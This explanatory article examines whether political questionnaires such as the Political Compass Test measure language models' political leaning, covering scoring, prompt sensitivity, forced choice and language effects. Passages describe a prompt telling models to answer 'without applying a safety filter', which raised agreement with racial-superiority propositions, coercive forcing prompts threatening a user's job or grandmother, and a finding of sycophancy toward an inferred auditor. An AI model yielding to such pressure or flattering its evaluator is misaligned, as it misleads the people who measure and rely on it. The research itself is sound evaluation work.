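# Why a language model's outputs do not reliably reveal its political leaning

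## What political tilt in a language model means

Political tilt in a language model is a lasting tendency to favour one political side across many situations. Researchers began looking for it in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most have reported a lean to the left. They either give the model a political questionnaire written for people or score the text it writes on political subjects. Either way, the result depends on both the model and the researchers' procedure.

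Whether a model leans politically matters to users, developers and governments. People ask chatbots about parties, candidates and issues at election time, as Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) notes of its model, Claude. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people trust it to be objective. Fortune (2025) described a growing campaign by the Trump administration against "woke AI", including an executive order on neutral AI, and reported that Anthropic was publicising its own measurements of political even-handedness at the same time.

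### How a model comes to give an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains it to predict the next word across a vast body of writing. The result, called a base model, is not good at answering questions or following instructions, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank alternative answers and the developer trains the model to favour the kind they ranked higher.

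The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens, with lower values favoring them more. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same output twice, as Pozo Ramos explains in *temperature*, and outsiders can no longer change the setting on some current models. For example, Anthropic's interface for developers rejects any value but 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher who wants to know how much the answers vary therefore has to ask the same question many times.

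A system prompt is a block of instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In chat apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, the developer writes it. Most political tests instead use the API (application programming interface), which lets a script send thousands of questions, and whoever runs the test writes the system prompt or leaves it out. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that changes to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API. It also states that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, and that chats with web search use other versions. Anthropic has found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is. An API test with no system prompt therefore examines a somewhat different system from the one most people use.

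### The first findings of a left lean

Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, a magazine article by the researcher David Rozado, reported that four popular political quizzes all classed ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. Academic work followed within weeks. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, turned to voting advice applications, which are websites that compare a voter's answers with the positions of political parties. They put the 38 statements of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat to ChatGPT, told it to reply "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and entered the replies on the site. The best match was the Greens, at 72.4%, and the worst was the nationalist party, at 38.2%. The 30 statements of the Dutch StemWijzer also put the Greens first, and the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, placed ChatGPT on the libertarian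 left. (The paper's total of 630 statements counts repeats. The three instruments hold 130 between them, and five further runs of the German and Political Compass sets supply the other 500.)

Hartmann and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with the German electorate is weaker than it looks. They divided each party's match score by the sum of all six scores and treated the result as the probability of a vote for that party. The Socialists came out 13.7 percentage points above their real share. But match scores differ much less between parties than votes do. Answers that matched all six parties equally would give each party 16.7%, which would put the Socialists, with about 5% of the rescaled vote, more than 11 points too high.

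Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with people instead of parties. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they recorded the probability the model gave to every option, and compared that distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Their similarity score for a question with N options is

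1 − W / (N − 1),

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of probability-moving that turns one distribution into the other, with a move between neighbouring options costing 1. Suppose that all respondents chose the first of four options. A model that put all its probability on the second would score 0.67, and one that put it all on the fourth would score 0.

Averaged over all questions, OpenAI's base model davinci was about as close to liberals (0.774) as to conservatives (0.773). The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, was closer to liberals (0.721) than to conservatives (0.683). It was also further from both groups than davinci was, partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while people who share an ideology still disagree with one another. Its lean varied by topic, and on religion it came closest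 to conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether these results would carry over from multiple-choice questions to ordinary conversation.

The basic result also held in six more recent models. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave these models three questionnaires under a default prompt, which contained the question but nothing about the user or the purpose. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

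### Four things that go by the name of bias

These studies measured the positions a model endorses, where endorsing a position means only that the model's output picks or states it. (Santurkar and colleagues use "opinions" as shorthand and do not attribute opinions to the models.) An answer's stance is the position it takes on one issue. But "bias" also commonly refers to slanted explanations, unequal help and unequal decisions, and a model can show any of these without the others.

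Slant is favour shown to one side through selection, emphasis, order or wording, and a text can have it without taking a stance. OpenAI notes that an answer with no factual errors can still be one-sided in its framing or choice of evidence, and it scores "asymmetric coverage" separately from the expression of political opinions. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) makes the same distinction and looks at which aspects of an issue a text stresses, which actors it foregrounds and what tone it uses.

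Unequal help shows up only in a comparison. Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a Republican health policy, another asks for one in favour of the Democratic alternative, and the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. Both users asked for a one-sided essay, so the fault is the difference in how much the model helped them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for this difference with paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in political perspective. The company concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures might give quite different results.

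A model can make unequal decisions when it sorts material, for instance when it labels news as misinformation or posts as hate speech. A biased model might flag an insult more readily when the target belongs to one party. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) found that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to such bias in stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against something. This gap matters because people who measure political tilt often use a model for this task.

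The evidence so far is against a simple link between a model's questionnaire score and its labelling errors. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instructed models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families to adopt various political personas and then label text. In hate-speech detection, the persona mattered less than the size of the model and the group under attack. The effects varied with the task and the dataset, and did not follow from the persona's place on the Political Compass.

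### An example of slant without a stance

This example and its figures are invented. A state budget office forecasts that a $15 minimum wage would raise earnings for 900,000 workers and eliminate 60,000 jobs. A user asks a model what the policy would do. The model might write either of these answers.

- Answer A: "A $15 minimum wage would raise pay for 900,000 workers. Business groups say it would also cost 60,000 jobs."
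- Answer B: "A $15 minimum wage would destroy 60,000 jobs. Unions say it would also raise pay for 900,000 workers."

Both answers give the same two figures, and neither recommends anything. A stance scorer (a person or program that sorts texts into "for", "against" and "no position") should label both answers "no position". A fact-checker would find both figures in the forecast.

Many readers would still guess that the author of A likes the policy more than the author of B does. The budget office forecast both the gain and the loss, but Answer A opens by stating the gain as fact, then attributes the loss to business groups, an interested party. Answer B attributes the gain to unions, also an interested party, and uses "destroy" where A uses "cost". *Poli-Bias* (2026), a framework for testing how models analyse international conflicts, scores these devices separately. "Destroy" is loaded wording,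 while "business groups say" is a hedge, which signals that the claim is less than certain. A scorer that looks only for a recommendation would not record either device.

One such answer is poor evidence of tilt, however, because any answer has to put some fact first. If a model wrote A half the time and B half the time, a reader could fairly complain about each answer, but the model would have no tilt on this issue. A model with a tilt would consistently write more answers like A than like B, on rent control and policing as well as wages, however the user worded the request.

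### What a score is made of

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. Validity is how well a score reflects what its users think it measures. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

A simple model of a political test score separates the two problems:

observed score = tilt + instrument effect + context effect + noise

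The instrument effect is what the particular questions, answer options and scoring rule add to the result. The context effect comes from what surrounds the question, such as the system prompt, the language and any hint about who is asking. Noise is the variation that remains when a researcher sends the same input again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that negative scores mean left and that a model has a tilt of −1. The instrument adds −2, the context adds −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. A single run will score around −4, give or take 2. The average of n runs has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 runs and 0.02 for 10,000. But the average still converges on −4, four times the model's tilt, because the instrument and context effects are the same in every run and averaging doesn't remove them.

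In the main German run by Hartmann and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers matched the Greens 17.1 percentage points better than the Conservatives. The lead was 9.2 points when they entered the identical prompts again, and 30.2 when they changed the prompts' formality. The Greens came first or tied for first in all six runs, so the direction of the tilt looks reliable, but not its size. Each variant ran only once, so the results don't show how much of the 30.2 came from the formality and how much from the random variation that moved the lead by about 8 points between identical runs.

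The remedy is to vary the conditions as well as repeat the runs. Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics built on this idea, estimates how far a score generalises to other conditions the researcher would have found equally acceptable (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, works out the arithmetic for language models. The error from each source shrinks only as more examples of that source are sampled, so reducing error from prompt wording takes more wordings, and reducing error from the judge (the model that scores the answers) takes more judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly describes adding questions as futile when the error comes from judges that favour different systems.

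On a safety benchmark, Messing found that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats of everything cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%. In his safety and ideology applications, conventional standard errors, which leave out some sources of variation, were 53–70% smaller than those that included them.

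Varying the conditions cannot remove the effects of what all the conditions share. Debevc and colleagues averaged Political Compass Test results over 300 configurations of wording, language, answer format and other features. This cancels much of the effect of any one prompt's quirks, but not the effects of the test's own statements and weights.

The equation also oversimplifies. It represents the context effect as a fixed amount, but Törnberg and Schimmel found that the same statement about the user shifted some models much more than others. It represents tilt as a single number, but *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model with a moderate average can have strong positions that offset each other across issues. Similarly, text-davinci-003 leaned one way overall and the other way on religion.

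Validity is the harder problem because there is no answer key for political tilt, as there is for a mathematics benchmark. The nearest substitute is to see whether several tests with different faults agree, which is why *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) gave 24 models 11 political orientation tests. But agreement is weaker evidence if the tests share a fault, and nearly all tests of this type require the model to choose from a list of answers.

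## How a questionnaire turns answers into a political position

The Political Compass Test, which dates from 2001, is one of the questionnaires researchers most often give to language models. It turns 62 answers into a point on a map with two axes. The scoring rule is not public, but researchers have recovered it almost exactly and can now work out which answers, and which answering habits, lead to a given position.

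### The test and its users

The 62 propositions fill six pages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, count 7 on the country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. One economic proposition is that if globalisation is inevitable, it should serve humanity before transnational corporations. The respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

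Each option carries a fixed number of points on one axis, and the test converts the two totals into coordinates that run from −10 to +10. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use this conversion, which they take from earlier work on ChatGPT:

economic coordinate = economic points / 8 + 0.38

social coordinate = social points / 19.5 + 2.41

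Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. Positive numbers mean right and authoritarian.

Researchers use the test partly because it takes little computing power. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) needed millions of responses, and free-text answers would have taken too much computing power. The paper therefore presents its results as positions on this test, not as evidence of how models reason about politics without constraints.

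Maxim Lott, a television producer, gives the test to chatbots every day and publishes the results on his website TrackingAI. His prompt tells the chatbot to use only the four options and encourages it to justify its choice in two to five sentences. If the chatbot refuses ten times, the site marks the refusal and scores the chatbot's most recent answer to that question, so a chatbot that stops answering keeps its old position. Every run uses the same prompt and propositions, so averaging over many days cannot remove their effects.

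### How 372 sets of answers exposed the scoring

Debevc and colleagues generated 372 random sets of answers, submitted each one to the official scoring page and recorded the two coordinates it returned. If every option is worth a fixed number of points, each submission gives one linear equation per axis, with the point values as the unknowns. Linear regression finds the point values that best fit all the equations.

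The 62 items have four options each, or 248 in total, but the rule has only 187 unknowns. Adding a point to every option of one item and taking a point from every option of another changes nobody's total, so only the differences between an item's options matter. Each item has three of these differences, which makes 186, and the overall baseline is one more. The researchers fitted the rule to 322 submissions and checked it on the other 50, where its predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points.

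The recovered rule has 18 items that affect only the economic axis, 43 that affect only the social axis, and one that affects neither. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report the same counts. The item with no effect states that a genuine free market requires restrictions on the power of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies. Debevc and colleagues tried all four answers to it on the official page, and the coordinates did not move. The weights don't explain why the test includes it. Gurgurov and colleagues used an older reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social items, which counts the item with no effect and one of the 18 economic items as social.

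The economic axis has 18 items and the social axis has 43. Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, more than twice the average shift of 0.47 points on the social axis. Each axis can therefore cover the full range from −10 to +10, since 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 are both about 20.

### What the test gives a model that ignores the questions

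Suppose a model always picks the first option, "strongly disagree". This has almost no effect on the economic axis, because agreement counts as left on nine items and as right on the other nine. On the social axis, agreement points one way on 31 items and the other way on 12, leaving a surplus of 19. An extreme answer lies about 0.235 points from the middle of an item's range, so the surplus should move the social score by roughly 19 × 0.235, or 4.5 points. Debevc and colleagues put such a model's position at about (0, +4.36).

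They describe this position as authoritarian, but it may actually be libertarian. Elsewhere in the same paper, a prompt that made models agree more readily, for instance with propositions about racial superiority and one-party states, moved the social score in the authoritarian direction. Constant disagreement should then move it in the libertarian direction. If so, a habit of disagreeing would look like part of the libertarian lean that researchers keep finding. Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. This doesn't establish that the models have such a habit, because a model whose answers really were libertarian would also have to disagree with most of these items.

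To offset such habits, Debevc and colleagues spread their runs over four arrangements, reversing the order of the options, their labels (such as A to D), both, or neither. Across the four, a model that always picks the first option or always picks "A" chooses "strongly agree" as often as "strongly disagree", so its average score falls at the centre. The method does not correct for a model that picks "agree" wherever it appears.

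Random answering also averages out at the centre, but a single random run can land some way from it. The standard deviation is 1.98 points on the economic axis and 1.24 on the social axis. A model that picked its answers at random would land at least 3 points left or right of the centre on the economic axis about one time in eight, so a single score of −3, which sounds firmly left, could be chance. The same model would land in the left-libertarian quarter of the map one time in four.

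Models that respond to the propositions vary much less than random answers would. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran five models four times each in English, Spanish and French, at a temperature of 0.5. Across the runs, the difference between a model's scores in two languages typically had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and never more than 1.09. In English, GPT-5.2 averaged −5.7 on the economic axis and −6.1 on the social axis, far outside what random answers would produce. One run of a capable model is therefore a fair guide to the results of repeating the same prompt, though it provides little evidence about other prompts.

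### Three ways to score near the centre

A score near (0, 0) might come from mild answers on both sides, strong answers that cancel out, or answers unrelated to the propositions. The coordinates are the same in all three cases, so Debevc and colleagues looked at the model's most probable answer to each item.

They calculated two shares. Directional agreement is the share of items on which the answer points in a chosen direction, here left or libertarian. Extremeness is the share on which the answer is one of the two "strongly" options. Random answers give 0.50 on both. (For directional agreement on the social axis, the researchers score the groups of 31 and 12 items separately and average the two results. Otherwise a model that always gave the same answer could reach 0.72.) These are the results with no persona, meaning no instruction to play a political role:

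| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian | "Strongly" options, economic | "Strongly" options, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
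| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The smallest Gemma model scores near the centre of the map, but the test has detected no political signal in its answers. The model is not moderate, since it chooses a "strongly" option almost four times in five. It is also unlikely to hold strong positions that cancel out, because those should shift when the prompt assigns a political role, and its directional agreement stays at 0.50 under every role.

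At the other end, Gemma 3 27B leans left on economic questions, but not uniformly. Its share of 0.71 means that about 13 of the 18 answers point left and 5 point right.

A score can also become more moderate while the answers keep their direction. When the researchers told the same model to answer as a centrist, the share of its economic answers that used a "strongly" option fell from 0.61 to 0.21. The share of economic answers pointing left fell only from 0.71 to 0.64, and the share of social answers pointing libertarian barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71. Most of the movement towards the centre came from the model giving weaker versions of the same answers.

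Gurgurov and colleagues found that larger models scored further towards the libertarian left in all three model families they tested. Larger models may have a stronger tilt, as is often claimed, or smaller ones may respond too erratically for the test to place them anywhere but the middle. In the table, the shares pointing left and libertarian rise with size in both families, and for the smallest Gemma model they are at chance. At least part of the apparent shift therefore comes from larger models responding more consistently to the propositions.

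Assigning roles is another way to check that the test measures something, because a model that ignored the content of the questions could not answer in role. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 with no role, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. Models mostly failed, however, to be both authoritarian and left-wing. When assigned that combination, the seven models above the smallest gave left-wing economic answers 74% of the time, but authoritarian social answers only 48% of the time. Explicit refusals appeared in only about 0.04% of the written explanations of social answers, so refusals do not explain the failure. Training data, safety training and how the test defines "authoritarian" are all possible causes.

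### Three hundred ways of asking

The eight models in the table have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and Debevc and colleagues tested each under 300 configurations. A configuration combines one of 14 languages with a choice of introduction, instruction wording, question order, answer labels and option arrangement, plus a version of the persona if there is one. They chose the 300 from 134,400 possible combinations using Latin hypercube sampling, which picks a small set that still covers every setting of every factor about equally, so each language appears about 21 times. They also repeated the exercise at three levels of numerical precision, because people often compress these models to run them on cheaper hardware, and found that compression mattered least.

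In the main experiment, the researchers calculated an expected score for each proposition from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer labels, without having it write anything. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.7 and "disagree" 0.3, for example, the item contributes 0.7 times the points for "agree" plus 0.3 times the points for "disagree". This removes the randomness of sampling a single answer, and the probabilities still show how uncertain the model was.

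Two kinds of variation then remain, and the law of total variance separates them. If C is the coordinate and s is a configuration,

Var[C] = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s]).

The first term is the variance of the score within one configuration, averaged over all of them. It comes from the model's spreading its probability over several answers, and the paper calls it response entropy. The second term is the variance of the expected score from one configuration to the next, which the paper calls prompt sensitivity. The researchers split it further into a part for each factor, such as language, and a remainder:

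Var_s(E[C | s]) ≈ σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K² + σ²_res.

In an invented example, a model has an expected score of −2 with one wording and −4 with another, and a variance of 1 within each. The variance between the wordings is also 1, so the total variance is 2. Someone who tests only the first wording, even a thousand times, will estimate −2 precisely but miss half of the variance.

### Language, instructions and temperature

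Language was among the largest of these factors. It often shifted a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, but it rarely changed the order of the personas, so a model playing a libertarian leftist stayed nearer that corner of the map in every language. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian, which have less training text, moved scores about as much as French and German did. Debevc and colleagues conclude that models' political associations are much the same across languages, with some drift from translation.

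The gap between two particular languages can be much larger than that average shift. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points further right on the economic axis in French than in English, while GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear shift. When they ranked the five models in Spanish or French instead of English, four or five of the ten pairs switched order, though some of those pairs were nearly tied. To check whether the official translations caused the shifts, they repeated the test with machine translations, and 12 of the 13 clearest shifts kept their direction and remained clear.

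The way the prompt is written also affects the score. Reminding the model that the questions belong to a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. The order of question and options had a small effect. The most dramatic instruction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models answered in free text first, this instruction moved the social score towards authoritarian in all 12 model versions tested, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. The same prompt raised agreement with propositions about racial superiority and one-party states.

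It might seem that a temperature of zero would give a steadier measurement. Debevc and colleagues checked this on the four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and found that the total variation stayed about the same. At high temperatures it comes mostly from the spread of probability over several answers. At low temperatures the model commits almost entirely to its likeliest answer, and small changes of wording can flip that answer outright. A researcher who uses one prompt at temperature zero sees neither kind of variation and may take the result for a stable one. The paper recommends a temperature of 1 as a compromise. (It also says that this setting gives the strongest political signal, but by its own curves the signal, measured as the distance between personas, is strongest at zero.)

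In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that the phrasing of the prompt affected models' scores, while ordinary generation settings hardly did. They also trained models further on eight collections of text, some political and some not, and ran about 3,000 tests. The training changed the scores, but political text did not change them differently from neutral text. If training on political text were changing a model's political position, its effect on the scores should have differed from that of neutral text. This suggests that the score responds to changes in a model that have nothing to do with politics.

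### Writing an answer before choosing an option

In a separate English-only experiment, Debevc and colleagues let the models write a free-text answer first, then added a short cue such as "Final answer key:" and read off the probabilities of the four labels as before. Compared with direct choice, the scores moved 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards libertarian, but the shifts varied so much between models that the researchers could not rule out an average shift of zero. When the Qwen models also reasoned before answering, the differences from direct choice grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. These comparisons use only 12 matching prompts per model, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

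The estimate of reasoning's effect rests on many more matched prompts. In the Qwen models, switching reasoning on moved the economic score left by 0.33 points on average and reduced the typical spread on the social axis by 44%. Because the position moved as well as the spread, the greater consistency can't be read simply as a better measurement of the same position. The two modes also ran with different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

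The last step, converting the written answer into one of the questionnaire's options, worked well for most models. When an answer stated an explicit choice, the assigned option matched it 95% of the time. The match rate was 75% for the smallest Gemma model, so part of its score depends on the conversion rather than on what it wrote.

### Do the coordinates predict anything else?

A position on the map would matter more if it predicted how a model behaves in other work. In the hate-speech test by Debevc and colleagues, which used 13,320 texts about ten groups, the political persona mattered less than the model's size and the group targeted. When the persona or its wording changed, the average predicted probability of hate varied with a standard deviation of at most 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the eight models had a 0.69 chance of ranking a hateful text above a harmless one for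 texts about LGBTQ+ people and a 0.57 chance for texts about women, where guessing would give 0.5.

In the other labelling task, the models decided whether each of 30 debate topics took a positive or negative view of its subject. Left-wing personas lowered accuracy by 9.9 percentage points, right-wing personas by 11.1, and centrist personas by 2.6. Playing a strong political role made the models less accurate, and it made little difference whether the role was left-wing or right-wing.

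Neither task shows whether a model's own position, measured without a persona, correlates with errors against particular groups. The researchers have left that analysis for a later version of the paper, and it would rest on only eight models from two families.

### A questionnaire with a documented origin

Debevc and colleagues found no substantial revision of the Political Compass Test since 2001. Some questions that divided the parties then may no longer do so, and the test omits newer disputes. Lott counts the fixed wording as an advantage because it makes results easy to compare over time. This works for comparing this year's model with last year's, but the same answer can be radical in one decade and conventional in another.

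Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, raise other objections to the test. There is little documentation of how its propositions were written or tried out. Some are irrelevant, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", and others are loaded in ways that steer the respondent. They instead used political statements from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades.

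Their measure starts from the idea in political science that an ideology is a stable set of connected views. A model that agrees with a statement and also with its political opposite therefore has no ideology on that subject. For the left-wing statements, let A, D and N be the numbers of answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral. Then

Bias_left = (A − D) / (A + D + N).

Bias_right is the same calculation for the right-wing statements, and the final score is

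(Bias_right − Bias_left) / 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The researchers calculate it separately for economic and cultural questions. Suppose that a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its biases are 0.5 and −0.2, and its score is −0.35. A model that agreed with everything would score 0, where the Political Compass would put it more than 4 points off centre. On this scale too, though, a zero can mean either balance or indifference to the content.

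The study put 89 statements from the two questionnaires to 11 models. Each statement appeared in three versions (the original, a rewording and a political opposite) and with ten introductions, one of which was blank. Running each combination three times gave 88,110 responses. Nine of the ten introductions asked for free text, which a smaller model then sorted into "agree", "disagree", "neutral" and "unrelated". This classifier had a high F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.93 on a hand-labelled sample, but only after the researchers discarded every answer on which the classifier was less than 90% confident, about a third of the data. If the discarded answers were mainly the hedged ones, the remaining answers would make the models look more opinionated than they were.

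No model scored clearly on the right. Base models scored close to zero, with wide margins of error, and instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) scored further left. GPT-4 was near the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left of it. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their positions are mostly of historical interest.

GPT-3.5 scored further left on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey, and several other models looked more extreme on the Political Compass's cultural questions. The two questionnaires ranked the 11 models in only moderately similar orders, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.71 for economic questions and 0.6 for cultural ones. If there were no ties, the model further left differed between the questionnaires in 8 of the 55 possible pairs on economic questions and 11 on cultural ones.

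Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models. Their data show only that its results differ from those of the World Values Survey. To call the difference exaggeration, they have to assume that the survey is closer to the truth. The survey is certainly the better instrument for people, but nobody has validated it on language models, and two of the researchers decided for themselves which statements counted as left or right.

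The political position a questionnaire assigns can depend heavily on which statements it includes. In one example, GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that "Government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for". Many people could hold both views without contradiction, but the first answer is scored as right-wing and the second as left-wing.

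## What changes when a model must pick an option or answer briefly

In ordinary conversation, a model can, and often does, call a political question contested, set out both sides or decline to take one. A forced-choice test such as the Political Compass allows none of these responses, and a tight word limit leaves little room for them. A model with a slight preference then has to express it as a full position, and can get the same score as a model with a strong preference.

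### How a slight preference becomes a full position

In an invented example, a user asks a model whether the government should raise taxes on the rich. With no restriction, the model writes a balanced answer 95% of the time, argues for the tax rise 4% of the time and argues against it 1% of the time. A researcher then adds "answer yes or no". If the instruction removes the balanced answers and changes nothing else, then

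P(yes | must choose) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8.

The researcher would report that the model favours the tax rise 80% of the time, while an ordinary user would see it do so in one conversation in 25. In practice, the instruction to pick an option also changes the prompt, so it may shift the balance between yes and no.

A low temperature can exaggerate the preference further. With two options, the probability that the software picks the left-wing one is

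P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is the temperature and d is the gap between the scores the model gives the two options before the software turns them into probabilities. A small gap of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at 0.1. At zero the software always takes the higher-scoring option, so a model with this slight preference on every item would give the left-wing answer every time. Reading off the probabilities, as Debevc and colleagues did, avoids this exaggeration but still gives no information about how often the model would have chosen none of the options.

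A word limit has a similar effect on free text. A model that would have written two paragraphs for a policy and one against it has to leave something out, and it is more likely to drop the shorter side. If it does, and the scorer's categories are "left only", "right only" and "both", an answer that would have been two-thirds left-wing counts as "left only".

The side the model picks is still informative. These constraints apply equally to both sides, so a model with no preference should pick left about as often as right. A consistent lean needs an explanation, but that explanation may have nothing to do with politics. Barmettler (2026), in *Invisible coalition partner*, had models vote on Swiss referenda, and Grok and Mistral voted no on 83–94% of the proposals whatever their political direction. Mistral's approval rate was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh. Both models would look conservative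 on a set of referenda in which "no" was usually the conservative answer.

### Loosening the format step by step

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the answer format matters by relaxing it. The researchers first reviewed the literature and found 12 articles, up to February 2024, that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options, and some described this as a way to reveal the model's inherent biases. Only three of the 12 checked whether the result held under any change other than repeating the same prompt. In one of these, by Hartmann and colleagues, ChatGPT looked substantially more centrist when the statements were negated.

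In their own experiments, Röttger and colleagues tested up to ten models from 2023: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, a Mistral-based model called Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first showed each model the 62 propositions with the four options but no instruction to choose. They counted an answer as valid if it settled on one option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the remaining GPT model gave one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions. The two Mistral models gave the most valid answers, but still did not choose an option for about a quarter of the propositions.

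The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. The model argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. In 95 of the 100, it also stressed that it could not have an opinion. The 22 one-sided answers are a problem for both kinds of test, because a forced choice replaces them with something else and a count of disclaimers would treat them as neutral.

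The next four prompts increased in force. The first told the model to answer only with the option's label. The second added that it had to pick one of the four options, the third that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 models almost never did with any of the prompts. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to the first two prompts but stopped when the prompt mentioned consequences. Zephyr and one Mistral model gave the most valid answers with the mildest prompt, and the other Mistral model gave a valid answer every time. A study that uses a single forcing prompt can therefore end up comparing full sets of answers from some models with only a few answers from others.

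To see whether small changes of wording mattered, Röttger and colleagues kept the prompt about losing a job and paraphrased the opening question in ten ways. They used only the two models that nearly always complied, GPT-3.5 and the first Mistral version. Both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every wording, but they moved around inside it:

| Model | Opening question | Economic score | Social score |
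|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | how it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | its "perspective" on the proposition | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | how it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each pair of positions is about 3 points apart, which is more than the gap the test's website showed between Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself across the paraphrases on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view".

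The last experiment removed the list of options. The researchers asked the same two models to write about each proposition, for instance in a blog post or an opinion piece, and had GPT-4 classify the text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. The prompt still required a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

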